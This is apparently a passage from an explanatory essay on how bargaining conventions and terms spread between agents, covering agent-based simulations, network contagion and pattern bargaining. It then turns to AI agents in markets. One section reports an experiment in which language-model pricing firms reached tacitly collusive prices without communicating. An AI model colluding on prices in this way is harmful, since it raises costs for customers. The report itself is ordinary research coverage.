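LaCroix and O'Connor (2021), in *Power by Association*, simulated a similar effect between tagged groups. They wanted to explain why people can get worse terms because of their group even when they aren't personally at a disadvantage. Their main example is that women who earn at least as much as their husbands still tend to do more of the housework, which is puzzling if couples divide the work according to how well off each would be after a divorce.

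LaCroix and O'Connor's model has two groups of equal size, A and B, with 10 to 100 agents in total. Pairs divide 10 units, and in the results they present, agents can ask for 4, 5 or 6. Agents keep a separate record for each group, as in the model of Axtell and colleagues, but they start without memories and make no errors, so a convention is permanent once it forms. Most agents get nothing if talks fail, but a few members of B are powerful, meaning they have a higher disagreement payoff.

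In an example from the paper, an agent remembers opponents demanding 5 once and 6 three times. If it gets nothing when talks fail, it asks for 4, which would have earned it 16 units over those four negotiations, while asking for 5 would have earned only 5. If its disagreement payoff is 4, it asks for 5, which would have earned it 17. That higher demand can start a sequence in which its opponent learns to back down.

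LaCroix and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. In a population of 10, one powerful agent was enough to affect its whole group, B. The higher that agent's disagreement payoff, the more often all of B ended up with the larger share, and the less often B ended up with the smaller one. A single powerful agent had less effect in larger populations, but four powerful agents in a population of 40 had a stronger effect than one in a population of 10. The effect was especially strong when the disagreement payoff was 4 or more, because a powerful agent then had nothing to gain by asking for 4. The effect also appeared at much lower payoffs, where powerful agents would still have followed any convention that formed.

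This happens because members of A learn from the powerful agent and treat the rest of B in the same way. LaCroix and O'Connor therefore tested what happens when agents distinguish between individuals. In one version, agents had room for ten memories. An agent with only four memories of its current partner filled the other six places with its most recent meetings with other members of that partner's group. Ordinary members of B still did nearly as well as powerful ones, particularly in large populations, where agents took longer to get to know any individual. Ordinary and powerful members diverged only when the disagreement payoff was so high that powerful agents would never ask for the low share. Even then, ordinary members of B asked for the high share more often than for either of the other two shares.

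Fixed partners made a bigger difference. When agents had the same partner from the start, only the powerful agents benefited. When agents met at random for 100 rounds before settling with one partner, and the disagreement payoff was 4.5, 90 per cent of powerful agents and 31 per cent of the ordinary members of B ended up asking for the high share. The figure for ordinary members was twice what would be expected if nobody had been powerful. Even a short period of mixing can therefore affect agreements between pairs who later meet only each other.

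B can gain an advantage even when both groups have the same number of powerful members. In another version, each group had four powerful agents in a population of 40, but B's took part in twice as many meetings and learned from only half of them. Members of A therefore met B's powerful agents more often than members of B met A's, which gave B the advantage. The busy sellers in the worked example are similar. B also gained when disagreement payoffs varied within both groups and B's were higher only on average, although the effect shrank as the groups' payoffs overlapped more. In those runs, some agents got less than opponents whose disagreement payoffs were lower than theirs.

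The model shows how a few powerful agents can influence which convention forms. It doesn't show that they could overturn an existing 50/50 convention, which is harder because their opponents already have records full of demands for 50. LaCroix and O'Connor present the results as an account of how such inequality could arise, but think it unlikely that real populations develop conventions through this process alone. They also point out that the advantage could reinforce itself, because a group that gets better terms becomes richer, so more of its members can afford to let talks fail.

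### Networks of trading partners

In most of these models, anyone in one group can meet anyone in the other. In *Contagion*, Morris (1997) analysed how behaviour spreads when each player deals only with a few neighbours. Each player chooses one of two actions to use with every neighbour, which makes the model a network version of pooling. A player adopts the new action once a proportion $q$ of its neighbours use it. Morris asks for which values of $q$ the new action can spread from a small group to an infinite population.

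Each network has a highest value of $q$ at which this can happen, which he calls its contagion threshold. The threshold is never above 1/2. Players arranged in a line reach that limit, because each new adopter is enough to persuade the next player. On a square grid where players have four neighbours, the threshold is 1/4, and if they also deal with their diagonal neighbours, it rises to 3/8. More connections can therefore make it easier or harder for an action to spread, depending on which players they link.

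Groups whose members deal mainly with each other block the new action. Morris gives the example of families of four, in which each person deals with the other three and one outsider. If $q$ is above 1/4, a family that uses the old action never changes, because at most one of each member's four contacts uses the new one. On many networks, including the square grid, two conventions can coexist permanently when $q$ lies between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold.

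In the 30/50/70 game, $q$ is 40 per cent for a buyer to concede and 71 per cent for a seller to raise its demand. Suppose buyers and sellers alternate along a line and each deals equally often with its two neighbours. A strong seller's two buyers concede, because half the demands they face are for 70. The next seller on either side receives demands of 30 from one buyer and 50 from the other, so it keeps asking for 50 and the spread stops. For an ordinary seller to change, most of its buyers must also deal with someone who asks for 70.

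Koh and Morris (2022), in *Speed vs Resilience in Contagion*, found that behaviour often spreads fastest through the networks where it is hardest to start. A market might therefore keep its convention for a long time after a few strong sellers arrive, then change quickly when a few more do, so slow spread doesn't necessarily mean that a convention is secure.

### Spreading between similar deals

Terms can also spread between different kinds of deal, even if the same two agents bargain every time. In *Contagion through learning*, Steiner and Stewart (2008) analysed players who never face exactly the same game twice and rely on their experience of similar ones.

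In their example, two players each decide whether to invest. Investing earns θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 otherwise. Not investing earns zero. Investing is always better when θ is above 1 and always worse when θ is below zero. When θ is between zero and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest.

Players soon learn to invest when θ is above 1. When they face a game with θ just below 1, the other player has invested in most of the similar games they have played, so they invest again. Investing then looks attractive at slightly lower values, and the habit spreads downward step by step. The habit of staying out spreads upward from games with θ below zero. If players give equal weight to similar games on either side of the current one, the two habits meet at θ = 1/2. Long-run behaviour then doesn't depend on early play, even in games with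 two equilibria.

The same reasoning applies to the 30/50/70 game if deals differ in what the seller could get elsewhere. When the seller's alternative is worth more than 50 units, the seller always asks for 70, and the buyer learns to concede. The buyer then concedes in similar deals where the seller's alternative is worth a little less, and the seller learns to ask for 70 there too.

The spread stops when the seller's alternative is worth about 20 units. Buyers concede when at least 40 per cent of similar deals involved a demand for 70, so they start conceding when the alternative is worth slightly less than the value at which sellers switch from asking for 50 to asking for 70. At that switching point, buyers concede in about 60 per cent of similar deals. A seller with an alternative of 20 who asks for 70 therefore earns 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 on average, the same as by asking for 50.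 The Nash bargaining solution also switches from 50/50 to 30/70 at this value.

Steiner and Stewart's result is about the long run, and each step requires a lot of experience with deals of nearly the same kind. Their players also find out after each round what their other choices would have earned. In bargaining, a buyer knows this if the seller states its demand, but not if the buyer learns only that the talks failed.

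### Simulations with agents that never change

Researchers have also added committed agents to populations of simple simulated learners. In *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) did this with 100 agents who had to coordinate on one of three actions. For two of these actions, each player gained 10 units if both chose the same one, but lost 30 if they chose different ones. The agents belonged to groups, each with a supervisor that collected its members' results and sent back advice.

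The population settled on one of these two actions by about round 190. Yang and colleagues then replaced the 20 agents whose neighbours were best connected with fixed agents, which always chose the other action. By about round 450, everyone had switched to it. In general, though, changing an established norm took more fixed agents than steering a population that hadn't settled yet, and it failed when there were many possible actions. Fixed agents had a faster effect as supervisors than as ordinary members, because supervisors also influenced their groups through advice.

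In another test, Yang and colleagues let two groups of 100 agents develop norms at the same time. The groups always reached the same norm when more than about 20 per cent of meetings were between agents from different groups, but sometimes reached different norms when the share was lower.

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) studied committed agents that can swap places with their neighbours. Ordinary agents adopted whatever most of their neighbours had been doing, and a longer memory made them slower to change. When the committed agents stayed put, they had to make up about 25 per cent of the population to overturn a convention. When they moved even occasionally, about a tenth as many were enough, because they reached new neighbours over time.

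Moving around could have the opposite effect in bargaining. Suppose a strong seller accounts for 43 per cent of the demands that each of its five buyers hears, and all five concede. If it spread the same number of negotiations over ten equally active buyers, it would account for about 21 per cent of the demands each one hears, and none would concede. Agents in both sets of simulations also had no preference between conventions and lost nothing by switching, like the language models in the naming game.

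### Pattern bargaining

Unions sometimes spread terms deliberately through pattern bargaining, in which a union reaches an agreement with one employer and then presses others to accept similar terms. For decades, the United Auto Workers did this with General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. It chose one target company and could strike there while the other two kept producing, which gave the target a strong reason to settle. The union then used that settlement as a template for the other two.

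The pattern held best when the companies were in similar positions. It broke down around 1980, when Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and the union accepted lower pay there than at the other two. In 2023, the union bargained with all three at once. Ford settled first, and the others agreed to similar terms within days.

LaCroix and O'Connor mention unions and employers among the groups that their model might describe. But the car companies faced the same union and knew what their competitors had agreed to, so they weren't simply generalising from one negotiator to another. They also had a reason to accept the pattern, since it kept competitors from having lower labour costs. Pattern bargaining is therefore evidence that one agreement can set terms for others, and that a company in real difficulty can break the pattern. It is much weaker evidence on whether terms spread by accident.

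### Many clients using one model

Human sellers differ in their habits, but thousands of AI agents may run on the same model. In the 30/50/70 game, suppose one model represents sellers in more than 40 per cent of a pooling buyer's deals and always asks for 70. The buyer will then concede to all sellers, including those that use another model or none. A buyers' model needs a larger market share to do similar damage. If it always asks for 30, ordinary sellers start asking for 70 only once it represents the buyer in more than 71 per cent of their deals.

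A shared model could also improve terms for people who don't use it. Suppose buyers customarily get 30 and sellers 70. If buyers who use the model always ask for 50, they need to account for only 29 per cent of a seller's deals to bring the seller down to 50. Once most sellers have come down, the remaining buyers can ask for 50 too.

Some evidence suggests that language models keep behaving alike even when this hurts them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes coordination games in which Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for making different choices. People learned to differ, but language models remained about as similar as before. In the paper's own simulated freight market, where prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' decisions, agents running on the same model initially agreed very strongly. Whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules,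 not on the models.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using one algorithm throughout a domain is less of a problem than critics suppose. They doubt, for example, that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they think personal agency gives reasons both for and against it. Their argument is about a single algorithm that makes all decisions of a certain type, whereas in the bargaining example a model can change the terms for people who don't use it even if it handles well under half the market.

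AI agents could also make commitment easier. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain by sending someone with different incentives to bargain for them, typically someone less desperate to reach a deal. Human representatives with exactly the right preferences are hard to find, but an owner may be able to specify an AI agent's preferences. If many sellers did so, the share of strong sellers could pass the 18 per cent needed in the worked example. But buyers could do the same, and if both sides insisted on at least 70, no one would make a deal.

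#### Setting the terms without getting the most from them

A pricing experiment shows that one model can raise prices for a whole market and still benefit less than its competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four low-cost language models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model) set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods. The models couldn't communicate, but each saw the prices from the last 20 periods along with its own sales and profits.

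Markets with four Claude firms averaged 0.79 on the collusion index that Eschenbaum and colleagues used, and markets with four Gemini firms averaged 0.72. The average was 0.24 for DeepSeek and about zero for GPT, whose prices drifted too high to be profitable.

Gemini started with the highest price and settled at the highest price. Markets that combined Gemini with another model were generally more collusive than one would expect from markets where each model competed only with copies of itself. But in mixed markets, DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's competitors charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. The ordinary sellers in the worked example benefit similarly, because they get the higher price after others have taken the losses.

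The least stable model, GPT, also affected the other firms, and two GPT firms out of four were enough to stop any market from settling. But the firms set prices for simulated customers who didn't bargain or learn, so the experiment shows only how one seller's terms can influence other sellers that see them directly.

### Shared deal records

Agents can also learn from negotiations they took no part in, if they share a record of past deals. Shared memory already helps with other tasks, such as web navigation. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents that work for different users share advice on how to do a task but keep each user's preferences separate. In web navigation tests, their rate of correct steps was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than that of agents that used only their own user's history. Sharing helped most when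 an agent had little relevant experience of its own, as is the case for a buyer that meets a new seller.

Sharing other users' preferences was less useful, and in a coding test with the Gemma 4 model it lowered the average score from 58 to 50 out of 100, even though the system labelled the source of each preference and told the agent not to treat it as binding. Hu and colleagues didn't test negotiation, but preferences would be hard to separate from advice in a record of deals. A buyer might have accepted 30 units because sellers always insist on 70, or because it urgently needed the goods that day. If the record contains only the price, other buyers may mistake what one buyer accepted out of urgency for the going rate.

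In the worked example, a shared record would also make buyers concede sooner. A buyer with a private record of 1,000 demands, all of them 50 at first, needs about 930 negotiations before it begins to concede. By then it has refused strong sellers about 400 times, which may be more than those sellers can withstand. If 100 buyers share a record of the same length, each needs only nine or ten negotiations. Because they all use the same evidence, they begin to concede at the same time.

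It also matters whether the record includes failed deals. Suppose it includes only completed ones, and buyers usually ask for 50 but try 30 one time in ten. Strong sellers then make 43 per cent of sellers' demands but only 7 per cent of completed deals. Buyers who rely on this record will keep asking for 50. Many of their deals with strong sellers will fail, and the strong sellers' terms won't spread. But if everyone already trades at 30/70, the record will contain only deals on those terms, and a new buyer will probably ask for 30 from its first deal.

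In such a market, agents could adopt the terms without meeting the strong sellers who introduced them. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industrial agents, describes shared memories that new agents inherit from earlier ones and reports that language-model agents tend to repeat past behaviour from similar tasks.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that memories can carry behaviour from one agent to another. The researchers gave agents the accumulated memories of other agents, then measured the recipients' behaviour with personality tests. Across 20 pairs of agents, the memories moved the recipient's results about 60 per cent of the way toward the donor's. The tests didn't involve bargaining, so it isn't clear that a habit of conceding would transfer as well.

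In the same study, 50 agents could interact freely. In all ten runs, they mixed widely at first and then spent most of their time in lasting pairs. LaCroix and O'Connor found that this kind of early mixing can spread strong agents' terms before fixed partnerships form.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

As of October 2026, no published experiment, with people or with AI agents, appears to have tested the whole chain: buyers who deal with strong sellers concede to ordinary ones, ordinary sellers respond by asking for more, and the new terms last after the strong sellers leave.

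Several studies each cover one step of this process. In Project Deal, agents with stronger models got better prices. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, the strongest models' labels spread most often, though agents gave up nothing by adopting them. The Virginia experiment, in which newcomers adopted experienced players' terms, comes closest to the full process, although the newcomers might have reached those terms anyway.

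It is especially uncertain how ordinary sellers would respond when the agents are language models. Most of the models that spent a simulated year buying from the same suppliers didn't reliably use the prices those suppliers had already accepted. Ordinary sellers running on similar models might keep asking for 50 long after their buyers had begun asking for 30.
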